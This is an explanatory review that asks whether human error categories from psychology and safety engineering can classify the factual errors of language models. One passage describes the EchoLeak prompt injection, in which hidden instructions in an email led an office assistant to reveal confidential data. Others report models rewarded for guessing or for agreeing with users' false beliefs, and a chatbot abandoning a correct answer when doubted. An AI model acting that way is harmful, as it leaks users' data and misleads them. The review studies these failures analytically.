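# Classifying how language models get facts wrong using human error science

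## Background: human error, source memory and how models state facts

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Many people now ask them for facts, and some of what the models state is false. A model may give the wrong year for a treaty, credit a discovery to the wrong chemist, or cite a court case that doesn't exist. Writers on AI often call all such errors "hallucinations". A plainer term is "factual error", meaning a false statement about the world, whatever its cause.

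Psychologists have studied human error for over a century, and much of that work sorts errors by cause instead of by appearance. Two branches are relevant to factual errors. Researchers who study action and safety look for the point between intention and result where things went wrong. Memory researchers study how people come to remember things that never happened, or remember something true but credit it to the wrong source. It is an open question whether either set of distinctions can explain why a language model stated a falsehood and predict which fix would have prevented it.

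### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The best-known division of errors comes from the British psychologist James Reason. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), classifies errors by what the person intended. If the plan was sound but the actions departed from it, the error is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If the actions went as planned but the plan could not reach the goal, the error is a mistake. In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake, and so has a junior doctor who does not know that such patients need an adjustment. Three of these four patients get the wrong dose, and the dose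 alone is not enough to tell which kind of error caused it.

A doctor might also know the rule and skip it to save time. Reason calls this a violation, meaning a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without any wish to do harm. The category grew out of the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Reason recounts in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* that the reactor's operators shut down one safety system after another to finish a test. A milder example is the muddy track that walkers wear across a city park when they leave the planned paths.

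Reason built partly on the work of the American psychologist Donald Norman. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 from a personal collection, and defined a slip as an action other than the one the person intended. Norman proposed that the mind stores skilled actions as schemas, organised units of knowledge that each control a stretch of behaviour. An intention activates a top-level schema, which activates others beneath it, and each of these starts when the situation matches its conditions well enough. Slips can arise when the intention forms, when schemas gain or lose activation, or when the wrong schema starts. In Norman's example, a person drives to the fish store along a route almost identical to the route home. If the schema for the one different turn is too weakly active at the junction, the driver follows the habitual route home instead.

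Norman set aside errors of decision-making and problem-solving, which Reason calls mistakes. Norman's personal collection of slips includes only incidents that the person involved or an observer wrote down immediately, if possible with what the person had been thinking. Without a record of the person's thoughts, nobody could tell a driver who forgot to buy fish from one who decided not to.

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen classified human performance differently, dividing it into three levels by how much thought an activity takes. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure, as in cooking from a recipe. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no stored procedure applies, as when a cook whose oven fails partway through a recipe has to reason from what heat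 does to food. People find the shift to this level hard. Rasmussen quotes operators from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, who told Congress that they had still been trying to work out which procedure applied, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

Reason combined the two schemes by placing slips and lapses at the skill-based level and dividing mistakes into rule-based ones (the wrong antibiotic formula) and knowledge-based ones (the junior doctor). Rasmussen notes that the line between skill-based and rule-based behavior depends on a person's training and attention, so the same act may be skill-based in one person and rule-based in another.

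### Matching the remedy to the error

Safety engineers adopted these distinctions to decide what to change after an accident. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says training cannot eliminate slips and lapses because well-trained people make them on familiar tasks, but better design can make them rarer or less harmful. Mistakes require training based on good procedures. Violations require finding out why people break the rule, which may be unworkable. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), pairs types with remedies in a similar way and is the source of the examples and remedies below.

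| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Typical remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Sound plan, wrong action | Moving a switch up instead of down | Better design of controls, independent cross-checks |
| Lapse | Sound plan, forgotten step | Not indicating at a road junction | Checklists, reminders, fewer interruptions |
| Rule-based mistake | A rule that does not fit the case | Misjudging an overtaking manoeuvre in an unfamiliar, weak car | Drills, procedures for abnormal situations |
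| Knowledge-based mistake | No rule and too little knowledge | Misdiagnosing a fault in an industrial process | Training, diagnostic tools |
| Violation | A rule broken on purpose | Driving above the speed limit | Supervision, explaining the rule, removing reasons to cut corners |

The accidents in HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) show why a safeguard needs to suit the type of error. A tanker driver broke off to answer a telephone, forgot that the hose was still connected, and drove away, releasing about a tonne of flammable liquid. In another case, nobody had told an operator that a wider pipe now fed a tank, so the operator expected it to take 30 minutes to fill and ignored the high-level alarms. A reminder in the cab might well have prevented the first accident, but a reminder would not have helped the operator, who correctly followed a plan that was wrong. Cases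 like these can identify a missing safeguard, but they do not measure how many errors of each type a given safeguard prevents. HSE also warns that some errors fit no single category and need several measures at once.

Reason also describes a pattern in nearly all the types of error. When people lack the attention, memory, knowledge or clear signal they need to perform correctly, they fall back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. For example, someone who has just answered a run of riddles with oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke will almost certainly say "yolk" when asked for the name of the white of an egg. Reason estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit. In Wales in 1982, six people died when a driver took a double-decker bus under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove in a single-decker.

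This regularity matters for language models because a program built to predict likely text will tend towards familiar answers. We should therefore expect familiar-looking wrong answers from almost any cause of error, so such an answer is weak evidence for a particular cause.

### Memories without labels

Memory research adds an error that involves no faulty plan, in which a person remembers a claim correctly but is wrong about where it came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard framework for such errors. Source monitoring means judging where a remembered item came from, such as who said it or where one read it. The framework's central claim is that people infer a memory's origin from how much colour, sound, place, time, feeling and mental effort it contains, because the memory carries no label stating its origin. Someone who remembers the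 sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that it came from the radio.

Most such judgments are quick, but some involve reasoning. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell give an example in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*: someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that day. People can misjudge a memory's source because memories from different sources can have similar qualities. Some dreams, for instance, are more vivid than some waking events. Errors increase when attention was divided during the event, when two sources resemble each other, and when people judge hastily or by loose standards. In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, Mitchell and MacPherson (2017) describe a mildly embarrassing error, praising a restaurant to the friend who recommended it,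 and a more dangerous one, believing that one has taken one's heart medicine after only thinking about it.

In this framework, the same processes produce accurate and inaccurate judgments, so there is no separate fault to remove. Mitchell and MacPherson describe brain imaging work by Liang and Preston that gives this some support. In that work, people's source errors followed the reactivation of content from the wrong source. The framework also distinguishes remembering an item from remembering its source. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, note that people can recognise an item from less complete information than they need to identify its source.

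Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what people were told or perceived from what they produced themselves. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) tested it in 45 healthy young adults with 288 familiar word pairs. Participants either saw or heard a whole pair, such as "Laurel and Hardy", or got only "Laurel and" and had to supply the rest. Later they were given the first word and judged whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it, or not met the pair before. They recognised the pairs they had completed better than the pairs they had only perceived (89.8 against 82.8 per cent, after subtracting false alarms), but they mistook their own words for presented ones more often than the reverse. Speaking the pair aloud during study, instead of silently, made their later source judgments more accurate. The experiment used simple word pairs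 and delays of minutes, so it shows the direction of the bias but not how often such errors occur in daily life. Damage to frontal brain regions can disrupt source judgments far more severely, as in confabulation, the clinical word for false memories told without intent to deceive.

### Schacter's seven sins

The psychologist Daniel Schacter sorted memory failures more broadly, into seven "sins". *The seven sins of memory* (Schacter, 2021) reviews two decades of research on them. Three are kinds of forgetting: transience (access fades over time), absent-mindedness (attention was elsewhere) and blocking. Three are distortions: misattribution, suggestibility and bias, in which present beliefs reshape memories of the past. The last, persistence, is the unwanted return of a memory.

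Blocking means that a piece of information is in memory but temporarily out of reach, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. In Reason's studies, such states ended equally often in three ways: a deliberate search found the word, it came to mind unbidden, or the person came across it and recognised it. Experimenters can also produce a weak form of blocking by teaching people word pairs and then asking them, on seeing one word, to keep its partner out of mind. People later recall these partners less often than words they were never asked to suppress. Some replications failed, but Schacter reports that later meta-analyses found a modest, significant effect.

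Misattribution means crediting a memory or idea to the wrong source, and Schacter includes false recall and false recognition in it. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often remember hearing "needle" too. According to Johnson and Mitchell, the listeners thought of "needle" at the time and later mistook the thought for a word they had heard.

Suggestibility covers memories implanted by other people's suggestions. In studies from the 1990s, suggestive procedures gave 20 to 30 per cent of participants false memories of everyday events. In 2015, Shaw and Porter reported that 70 per cent of their student participants had developed a false memory of committing a crime as a teenager. When Wade and colleagues rescored the same reports in 2018, they separated students who seemed to remember the crime from those who merely accepted that it had happened, and the figure fell to between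 25 and 30 per cent. The measured frequency of a category with no agreed boundary therefore depends on who scores it.

Schacter regards the sins of memory as by-products of processes that make memory useful. In experiments by Carpenter and Schacter, people who correctly linked two related episodes also mixed up the episodes' details more often. If something similar is true of language models, preventing them from mixing up facts might also make them worse at combining facts.

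### How a language model states a fact

The facts in a language model's answers come from its weights and its prompt. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes. During training, software repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Facts that recur in the text leave traces in the weights, which normally stay fixed once people are using the model. The prompt is the question and whatever comes with it, such as a document, the conversation so far, or pages from a web search. A false answer about a document in the prompt points to a different problem from a false answer produced from the weights alone.

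A model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. The probability of a whole answer w₁ … wₙ to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

P(w₁ … wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A model can state an answer this way without having stored the fact. After the words "the architect of the bridge was", the most likely continuation is a name, whether or not the weights hold the right one. The finished sentence can read the same whether the model gave the best candidate a probability of 0.4 or 0.99. The software often picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Many current models produce thinking (text or computation that comes before the final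 answer), in which they can bring up related facts.

Developers then train the model further, using scores that people or automatic graders give its answers, to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scoring affects what a model does when it lacks a fact. Suppose a grader gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention (declining to answer or saying it does not know). A guess with probability p of being right gets p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, however small p is. Graders who like agreement can similarly reward answers that go along with a user's false belief. In both cases the scoring rule contributes to the error, and adding facts to the training text would not change that rule.

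Psychologists distinguish between encoding and recall in people, and the distinction matters for language models too. Reason contrasts forgetting the name of a new acquaintance, which the listener never took in, with forgetting an old friend's name during an introduction. A fact is encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one setting without being told the answer. A knowledge gap is an error caused by the fact's absence from the weights. A recall failure is an error about an encoded fact that the question does not bring out. Suppose a model names the wrong architect when asked who designed a town hall, but names the right one while writing a short history of the town square. The wrong answer is a recall failure, because the weights hold the fact.

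A single correct answer shows that a model has encoded a fact, unless it guessed correctly, which is likely for a yes-or-no question but unlikely for an architect's name. Repeated failures don't show that the fact is absent, because a wording nobody has tried might bring it out. A count of knowledge gaps is therefore at best an upper limit, and it can fall when researchers try more prompts.

Training blends countless documents into the same weights and keeps no record of which document contributed what, so models also lack information that source monitoring would need. A model can report where a fact came from if the training text named the source beside it; otherwise it can only produce a plausible source. Sources are easier to tell apart in the prompt, where markers usually separate the user's words from the model's own earlier output, although the model receives everything as one sequence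 of tokens.

### Three tests for a borrowed taxonomy

Categories from psychology can seem to fit a machine and still be useless. Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, faced this problem when he brought Reason's and Rasmussen's categories into that field. His 2008 papers *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* and *Thinking is Bad* set out criteria that yield three tests for language models.

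Different raters should sort the same errors into the same categories. Panko considers a taxonomy a failure if they don't, and gives 90 per cent agreement as the general goal, with 70 per cent perhaps enough for an exploratory study. Raw agreement can overstate consistency, because raters sometimes agree by chance. If two raters sort errors at random between two categories, each putting 80 per cent in the same category, they will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In this example, 70 per cent agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.06.

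**Types of human error have different causes.** A finished product shows what went wrong but seldom why. According to Reason, a step may be missing because the person never planned it, forgot the intention, left it out while acting, or overlooked its absence when checking. Rasmussen based his levels on watching experienced electricians look for faults, but Panko doubts that anyone could tell from a completed spreadsheet whether its author had followed a rule or reasoned from general knowledge. A false sentence from a model is also a finished product. But researchers can rerun the same model as often as they like with one thing changed and measure the computation inside it, which they can't do with the author of an old spreadsheet.

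**Its types respond to different fixes.** Panko asks for a justification of any distinction that doesn't change what people do. In a study by Allwood that Panko summarises, students made 327 errors while solving mathematical problems. Without prompting, they caught 83 per cent of their execution errors, such as wrong calculations, but none of the steps they had skipped. Skipped steps made up 9 per cent of all errors and 29 per cent of those that remained at the end. Checking their own work therefore helped with execution errors but not with skipped steps. The equivalent test on a language model applies the same fix to two types of error and measures its effect on each. If putting a reference document in the prompt removed knowledge gaps and recall failures at the same rate, an engineer deciding whether to supply one would not need to distinguish the two.

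## Proposals to sort model errors by human categories

In people, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, objected that language models perceive nothing, and proposed replacing the word with six terms from psychology. They hoped the new terms would lead to targeted remedies. Their examples come from early chatbots that newer models have since replaced.

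| Category | In people | In a language model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source amnesia | Remembering something but not where it came from | Producing content without its origin | LLaMA-2 describes detritivores (animals that eat dead matter) and then cites a paper that doesn't exist |
| Recency effect | Giving more weight to what came last | Favouring recent interactions that pleased users | GPT-4 correctly calls 17,077 a prime number in March 2023 and denies it in June |
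| Availability heuristic | Relying on what comes to mind easily | Relying on what the training text repeats often | GPT-3 refers to a nurse as "she" and a plastic surgeon as "he" |
| Suggestibility | Absorbing other people's suggestions into a memory | Absorbing falsehoods from the user's prompt | Bard solves a calculus problem, then drops the right answer when the user doubts it |
| Cognitive dissonance | Tension between conflicting beliefs | Tension left by contradictory training text | LLaMA-2 describes pit bulls as easy to train and, further down, as hard to train |
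| Confabulation | Producing false memories with no intent to deceive | Giving a confident but misleading answer | ChatGPT denies that a technical paper contains a formula that is in it |

Most of these categories rest on a single conversation. One conversation can show that an error is possible, but not why it happened. It also can't show that the model would make the same error again, because software usually picks tokens partly at random.

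Some of the examples also fit their labels badly. A gendered pronoun for an unspecified nurse is a sign of bias, but not a false statement about anyone. A dog can learn quickly and still be stubborn. In people, the recency effect mainly means that the last items on a list are the easiest to remember, but Berberette and colleagues use the term for a side effect of training models on human approval. They only speculate that this effect explains GPT-4's change of answer.

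They acknowledge that several categories overlap and that confabulation includes many errors that don't fit the others. They also trace recency, suggestibility and confabulation at least partly to the same cause, training that rewards answers people like. If they are right, an engineer would change that training whichever of the three labels applied. Their suggested remedies are mostly general too, such as having the model reflect on its output, or sampling more freely at the start of an answer than at the end. The remedy they tie most closely to particular categories is source monitoring, for source amnesia and suggestibility, but they did not test it.

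### Rival meanings of "confabulation"

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) had already argued in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that "confabulation", one of the six terms, suits language models better than "hallucination". They prefer it because confabulating means reconstructing something wrongly under the influence of existing knowledge, expectations and context, without noticing the error, and doesn't imply that the model senses anything. They concede that the word is less familiar and less evocative. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) agree in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, and would keep "hallucination" for speech recognition programs such as Whisper, which have a sound signal to misinterpret and sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke.

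Clinicians see confabulation mostly in people with severe memory impairment, such as dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome. The patient fills a gap in memory with an invented story and usually believes it. De Boer and colleagues see the same gap-filling in language models. They describe a model that repeats a falsehood from its training text as misinformed rather than confabulating, a distinction many writers ignore.

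However, a gap in memory is only part of the clinical account. According to *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010), several prominent models explain the syndrome by faulty control over retrieval, including a failure to check what is retrieved. In the study, patients and healthy people judged whether statements were true, such as one that has Moses taking two animals of each kind onto the Ark. Even healthy people often accept this statement, although they know that the story is about Noah. All the groups were more easily fooled when the wrong name was close in meaning to the right one, but only the confabulating patients were also unusually ready to accept unrelated names. Their problem was at least partly in checking, since they only had to judge complete statements, not recall the answers themselves.

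The two accounts suggest different fixes. If a model invents an answer because a fact is missing from its weights, it needs to be given the fact or allowed to abstain. If the fact is encoded but the model fails to use it to reject a wrong answer, a second pass over the answer might be enough. De Boer and colleagues use "confabulation" for both knowledge gaps and recall failures. They list missing information as one condition for confabulation and give the Moses question as an example of another.

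Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define confabulation much more narrowly, as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used to pick tokens. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, under identical instructions. They exclude consistent errors learned from bad training data, "lies" told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning because they hold that these have different mechanisms.

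This definition comes with a measurement. The researchers sample several answers to the same question and group those that mean the same thing, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

If six answers out of ten name G12C and four name G12D, the entropy is about 0.97 bits. If all ten name G12D, the entropy is zero, and the method gives no warning. The method groups answers by meaning because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would otherwise count as different answers. But in one of the paper's examples, it treated a full date and the year alone as different answers, and so flagged a correct date as a confabulation.

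Two years later, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) used "confabulation" to mean almost the opposite, a confident error that persists however one asks. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. By the first paper's definition, the wavering answer about sotorasib is a confabulation, but a popular misconception that a model always repeats is not, and de Boer and colleagues would not call it one either. The second paper's definition reverses both classifications.

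The narrower sense is still in use, and it sometimes includes a cause. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, another 2026 paper, describes confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, which leads to conflicting answers across samples. But conflicting answers don't establish that the knowledge is missing, since a model that gets the drug's target right in six of ten samples may well have encoded it. A count of "confabulations" is therefore hard to interpret without the definition used.

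### Error types from nuclear safety

Model errors can also be sorted by the stage of a task at which they occur, as safety engineers do with human errors. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) apply this approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers. They group what they call cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. These categories follow a 2017 report by Xing and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The report sets out the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), a method for analysing how operators' errors contribute to events at nuclear power plants.

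Suppose an agent looks up who designed a town hall and gives the wrong name. It may have overlooked the relevant line on a web page (observation), or mistaken the architect of a later extension for the original architect (understanding). It may have trusted a travel blog over the city archive (decision-making), or identified the right name but written down another (action execution). A clearer page layout might help with the observation error but would not help with the decision-making error.

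In this framework, the cognitive error is the last step in a chain of causes. The earlier causes are system factors, such as training data and the developer's standing instructions, and contextual factors, such as a vague request or a misleading web page. One failure can therefore have several causes and several possible fixes, as in the industrial accidents that HSE describes.

Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data. The assistant may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have distinguished them and followed the attacker's anyway. Public information doesn't show which happened, and investigators would need the full activity logs and the model's written reasoning to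 find out. Even that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

The framework is most useful when an agent leaves a long record of searches, pages and actions. A model that answers a one-line question from its weights leaves almost no such record. The prompt contains little it could overlook, and the four stages, if they exist at all, are hidden in the computation.

### Sorting by what the answer looks like

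Machine-learning researchers mostly classify errors by the text itself, not by their cause. One common method is to compare the output with a source, such as a document to summarise. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor refutes. Berberette and colleagues illustrate this with a Spanish sentence about a boy who jumps over a creek. A translation about a girl and a river contains intrinsic hallucinations, while adding that the creek is large is an extrinsic one, even though it might be true.

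Another division separates factuality, or agreement with the world, from faithfulness, or agreement with the instructions and the material in the prompt. A summary that corrects an error in the original document without saying so is factual but unfaithful. These terms also vary between authors. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with the training data or reality. That definition would exclude a harmless, true addition. Cossio covers causes in a separate chapter, under data, model and prompt.

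Some output-based schemes have labels that sound like causes. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines 11 types of hallucination, seven concerning faithfulness and four concerning factuality. The factual types are recall errors, inference errors, fabricated entities and fictional attributions (invented claims about real things). The paper defines a recall error as a wrong fact that results from the model's inability to recall or access the relevant knowledge.

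To build their training and test data, though, they had GPT-4o insert errors of a specified type into correct answers. GPT-4o was told to write something false, so its "recall errors" don't show that it failed to recall anything. The label describes how the finished sentence looks. A detector trained on this data often missed recall and inference errors or confused them with each other. Its F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100, were 36 for recall errors and 27 for inference errors.

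This limits what such schemes can explain, but they are still useful. Someone checking a summary needs to know whether a sentence contradicts the document, and can find out by reading both. That information alone isn't enough for an engineer who wants to prevent future errors.

### One invented paper, several labels

The detritivore conversation shows how the schemes differ. LLaMA-2 gave a short description of detritivores. When asked for a source, it cited a paper that doesn't exist and summarised it. If the description was correct, only the citation needs a label.

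| Scheme | Label for the citation | What would have to be true | Remedy the label suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Slip | The model had selected a real paper and wrote the wrong title | Check the text against the selected paper |
| Reason | Lapse | A suitable paper was encoded but did not come up | Ask in a way that brings it out |
| Reason | Mistake | The model had no paper to cite and produced a likely-looking one | Search the literature, or allow abstention |
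| Source monitoring | Reality-monitoring error | The model treated a title it had made up as one from its training text | Keep a record of where content comes from |
| Berberette and colleagues | Source amnesia | The model had the content but not its origin | Improve source attribution |
| Xu and colleagues | Fabricated entity | The paper does not exist | Look up the title in a catalogue |

Anyone with a library catalogue can confirm the last label. The other labels depend on what happened before the text appeared, and the conversation is compatible with all three of Reason's categories. Panko saw the same difficulty in finished spreadsheets, where even slips may leave no trace.

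Source monitoring seems to fit this error only partly. The content was right and the source was wrong, but a person who misattributes a fact typically credits it to a real newspaper or friend. People can also use perceptual detail to tell a memory from an invention because, according to *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), memories of outside events carry more of it. A text-only model has no sights or sounds to compare, and no record of which document supplied a fact. Calling this "amnesia" is slightly misleading, since it suggests that the model once had a record and lost it.

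If the invented title happened to belong to a real paper about something else, Xu and colleagues could no longer call it a fabricated entity, and a memory researcher would see a more ordinary misattribution. Yet the model might have produced the title the same way in both cases, by continuing with likely words, and matched a real one by luck. Labels based on output can therefore separate errors that share a cause, as well as group errors that don't.

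Asking the same model more questions would narrow down the possibilities. If repeated sampling gave a different nonexistent paper each time, the citation would be a confabulation in Farquhar's sense. If the model declined to name a paper once it could do so without penalty, the citation would be a forced fabrication. If rewording the question led the model to cite a suitable real paper, a lapse would become more plausible. None of these tests requires deciding whether the model has a memory like a person's.

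### Slips without intentions

A more basic objection is that Reason's categories apply only when someone intended to act. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* treats an event as an involuntary action, not an error, if the person didn't intend to act at all. If language models have no intentions, they can't slip, lapse or make mistakes in Reason's sense.

One could reply that the answer can be judged against someone else's intention, such as that of the user who asked for a real citation. This is enough to show that something went wrong, but not to distinguish a slip from a mistake, because that requires a plan between the goal and the answer. The judgment also depends on which goal is chosen. The invented paper is an error if the goal is to meet the user's request, but may be entirely successful if the goal is to produce likely text.

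The thinking a model writes before its answer could serve as the plan that Reason's distinction requires. If the model settles on one architect in its thinking but names another in its answer, the error can reasonably be called a slip. If it settles on the wrong architect in its thinking, the error resembles a mistake. This works only to the extent that the thinking reflects the computation that produced the answer. Many answers come with no thinking, and Reason's distinction has no clear application to them unless researchers can find something like a plan inside the model.

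The definition of confabulation has a similar problem. The phrase "without intent to deceive" separates confabulating patients from liars, but it excludes nothing when applied to a system without intentions. Berberette and colleagues say that they use "intention" metaphorically, which avoids attributing a mind to the model but doesn't restore the distinction. A behavioural test can draw the distinction better. If a model gives the true answer once the pressure to say something else is removed, its earlier statement was a knowing falsehood in a sense that researchers can check.

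All these researchers deny that their analogies assume a human-like mind. Ezell and colleagues describe cognitive errors as observable flaws in behaviour and as a source of hypotheses. De Boer and colleagues say the similarity is in behaviour and the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. This is a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism, because a category can be useful without any claim about experience, just as "leaking" describes a failure of both pumps and hearts.

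Psychologists expect a reminder to prevent lapses because they have a theory of how people forget. But if a model's error only resembles a lapse, that theory gives no reason to expect a reminder to work on the model. De Boer and colleagues compare consistency checks, document retrieval and cross-checking between models to the way therapists teach patients to question their perceptions. Engineers might reasonably try all three methods without the comparison to psychiatry. The analogy would contribute something if it predicted which errors each method would fix.

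### Do models err in human places?

The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders raise a different doubt in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025). They argue that human errors cluster at the edges of people's knowledge or when people are tired, and that someone who makes mistakes in calculus will often admit to not knowing the subject. Language models, they say, err at seemingly random times and across all topics, with the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. A model might be as likely to generate the claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong. If so, safeguards designed around human error patterns would be in the wrong places.

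Their essay offers examples, not measurements, and they concede that models, like people, prefer familiar answers and can change their answer when a question is reworded. The claim that model errors are random is also too strong. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found that their entropy score could partly predict errors. When one wrong and one right answer were chosen at random, the wrong one had the higher score about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models may have sounded equally confident throughout, but their answers tended to vary more when they were wrong.

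Better evidence comes from a study of puzzle errors by LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. The puzzles came from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, an AI system tried to edit a program for the correct rule so that it reproduced the error. This worked for about half of the human errors and for 51 to 63 per cent of the errors of two language models, one of them run at three levels of reasoning effort.

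The reconstructed rules of both people and models tended to be too simple or to fit only some of the examples. The most frequent error in both was relying on the wrong feature, such as recolouring the rightmost shape when the rule was to recolour the least common one. Such errors made up 45 per cent of the reconstructed human errors and, on a smaller set of puzzles, 43 to 64 per cent of the models' errors. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from those of models that outperformed people, but the classifiers did little better than chance.

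However, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates per puzzle was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between configurations of the models. Reason describes "error traps", situations that keep producing the same error in different people. These models seem to share more traps with one another than with people. That supports Schneier and Sanders on where to put safeguards, but weakens their case against common categories of error. A program can also reproduce an answer without resembling the process behind it. These results come from reasoning puzzles, and whether they hold for false statements of fact is an open question.

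### Can raters agree on a cause?

No study appears to have tested whether independent raters would agree when sorting false statements into Berberette's six categories. Even spreadsheet research had no such test of Reason's categories in 2008, when Panko wrote that someone would first have to establish whether they could be applied reliably to finished spreadsheets. Xu and colleagues report 80.6 per cent agreement between two annotators, but the annotators were judging whether an inserted error matched a label they already had, which is easier than choosing a label from scratch.

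Studies of reasoning errors suggest how such a test might turn out. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled errors in records of AI agents failing at reasoning tasks. They agreed on 86.8 per cent of 714 decisions, close to Panko's goal of 90 per cent. But Cohen's kappa was only 0.47, which implies that they would have agreed on about 75 per cent by chance.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, examined a category that resembles a lapse. A model working on a mathematical problem identifies a necessary detail, such as a rate that changes partway through, and later drops or misapplies it. An AI inspector checked 1,546 failures by twelve models, on problems in 11 languages, for evidence of this and other types of error. Half of the failures showed evidence of more than one type. The inspector's software assigned each failure to the first type that matched, so the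 lapse-like error accounted for between 26 and 76 per cent of failures, depending on the order of the tests.

Beesetty then asked native speakers of each language to judge 179 of the solutions. They agreed almost perfectly with the inspector on whether the answer was correct (a kappa of 0.93), but hardly more than chance on whether the model had noticed and then dropped a detail (0.09). On this second question, another group of native speakers agreed with the first fairly well (0.66) after Beesetty set aside the cases they found unclear, so people may be able to identify such an error with some reliability.

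The difference came mostly from the instructions, because the people had received a narrower definition and a worked example. When Beesetty gave the same AI model those instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64, again excluding the unclear cases. People and software can apparently agree on a lapse-like category if it has a precise definition. In this study, however, they could also see the working behind each answer, which a one-line factual answer doesn't provide.

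## What records of real errors show about causes

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o write their errors on request. Errors collected from ordinary use aren't artificial in this way, but the collections include only errors that someone noticed, and often only the finished text survives.

### Scientists judging answers about their own papers

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists question a system about their own papers, which is close to ordinary use. The system searched the papers for up to 60 relevant sentences and passed them to Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, which wrote the answer. Two scientists on the team wrote 68 questions, 28 about aircraft noise and 40 about testing materials without damaging them, and commented on every answer. They and a model developer then labelled the errors described in the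 comments.

The team condensed the labels into 20 error patterns in seven classes: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures. An answer could belong to several classes.

There is little evidence that people would apply these classes consistently. Of the 49 original labels, the scientists and the developer shared only 20. Fifteen came from the scientists alone and 14 from the developer alone, and the whole team settled the differences in three long meetings. Ten other scientists then wrote 12 questions each about their own papers and talked through the answers. All seven classes appeared again in their comments, but the team reused its existing labels wherever they fitted, which made that result more likely. Neither result shows whether two people would put the same answer in the same class.

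The ten scientists first commented freely and then worked through a checklist based on the classes. Only one mentioned invented citation details before seeing the checklist, but eight found some when using it. Counting only the free comments would have made these errors look rare.

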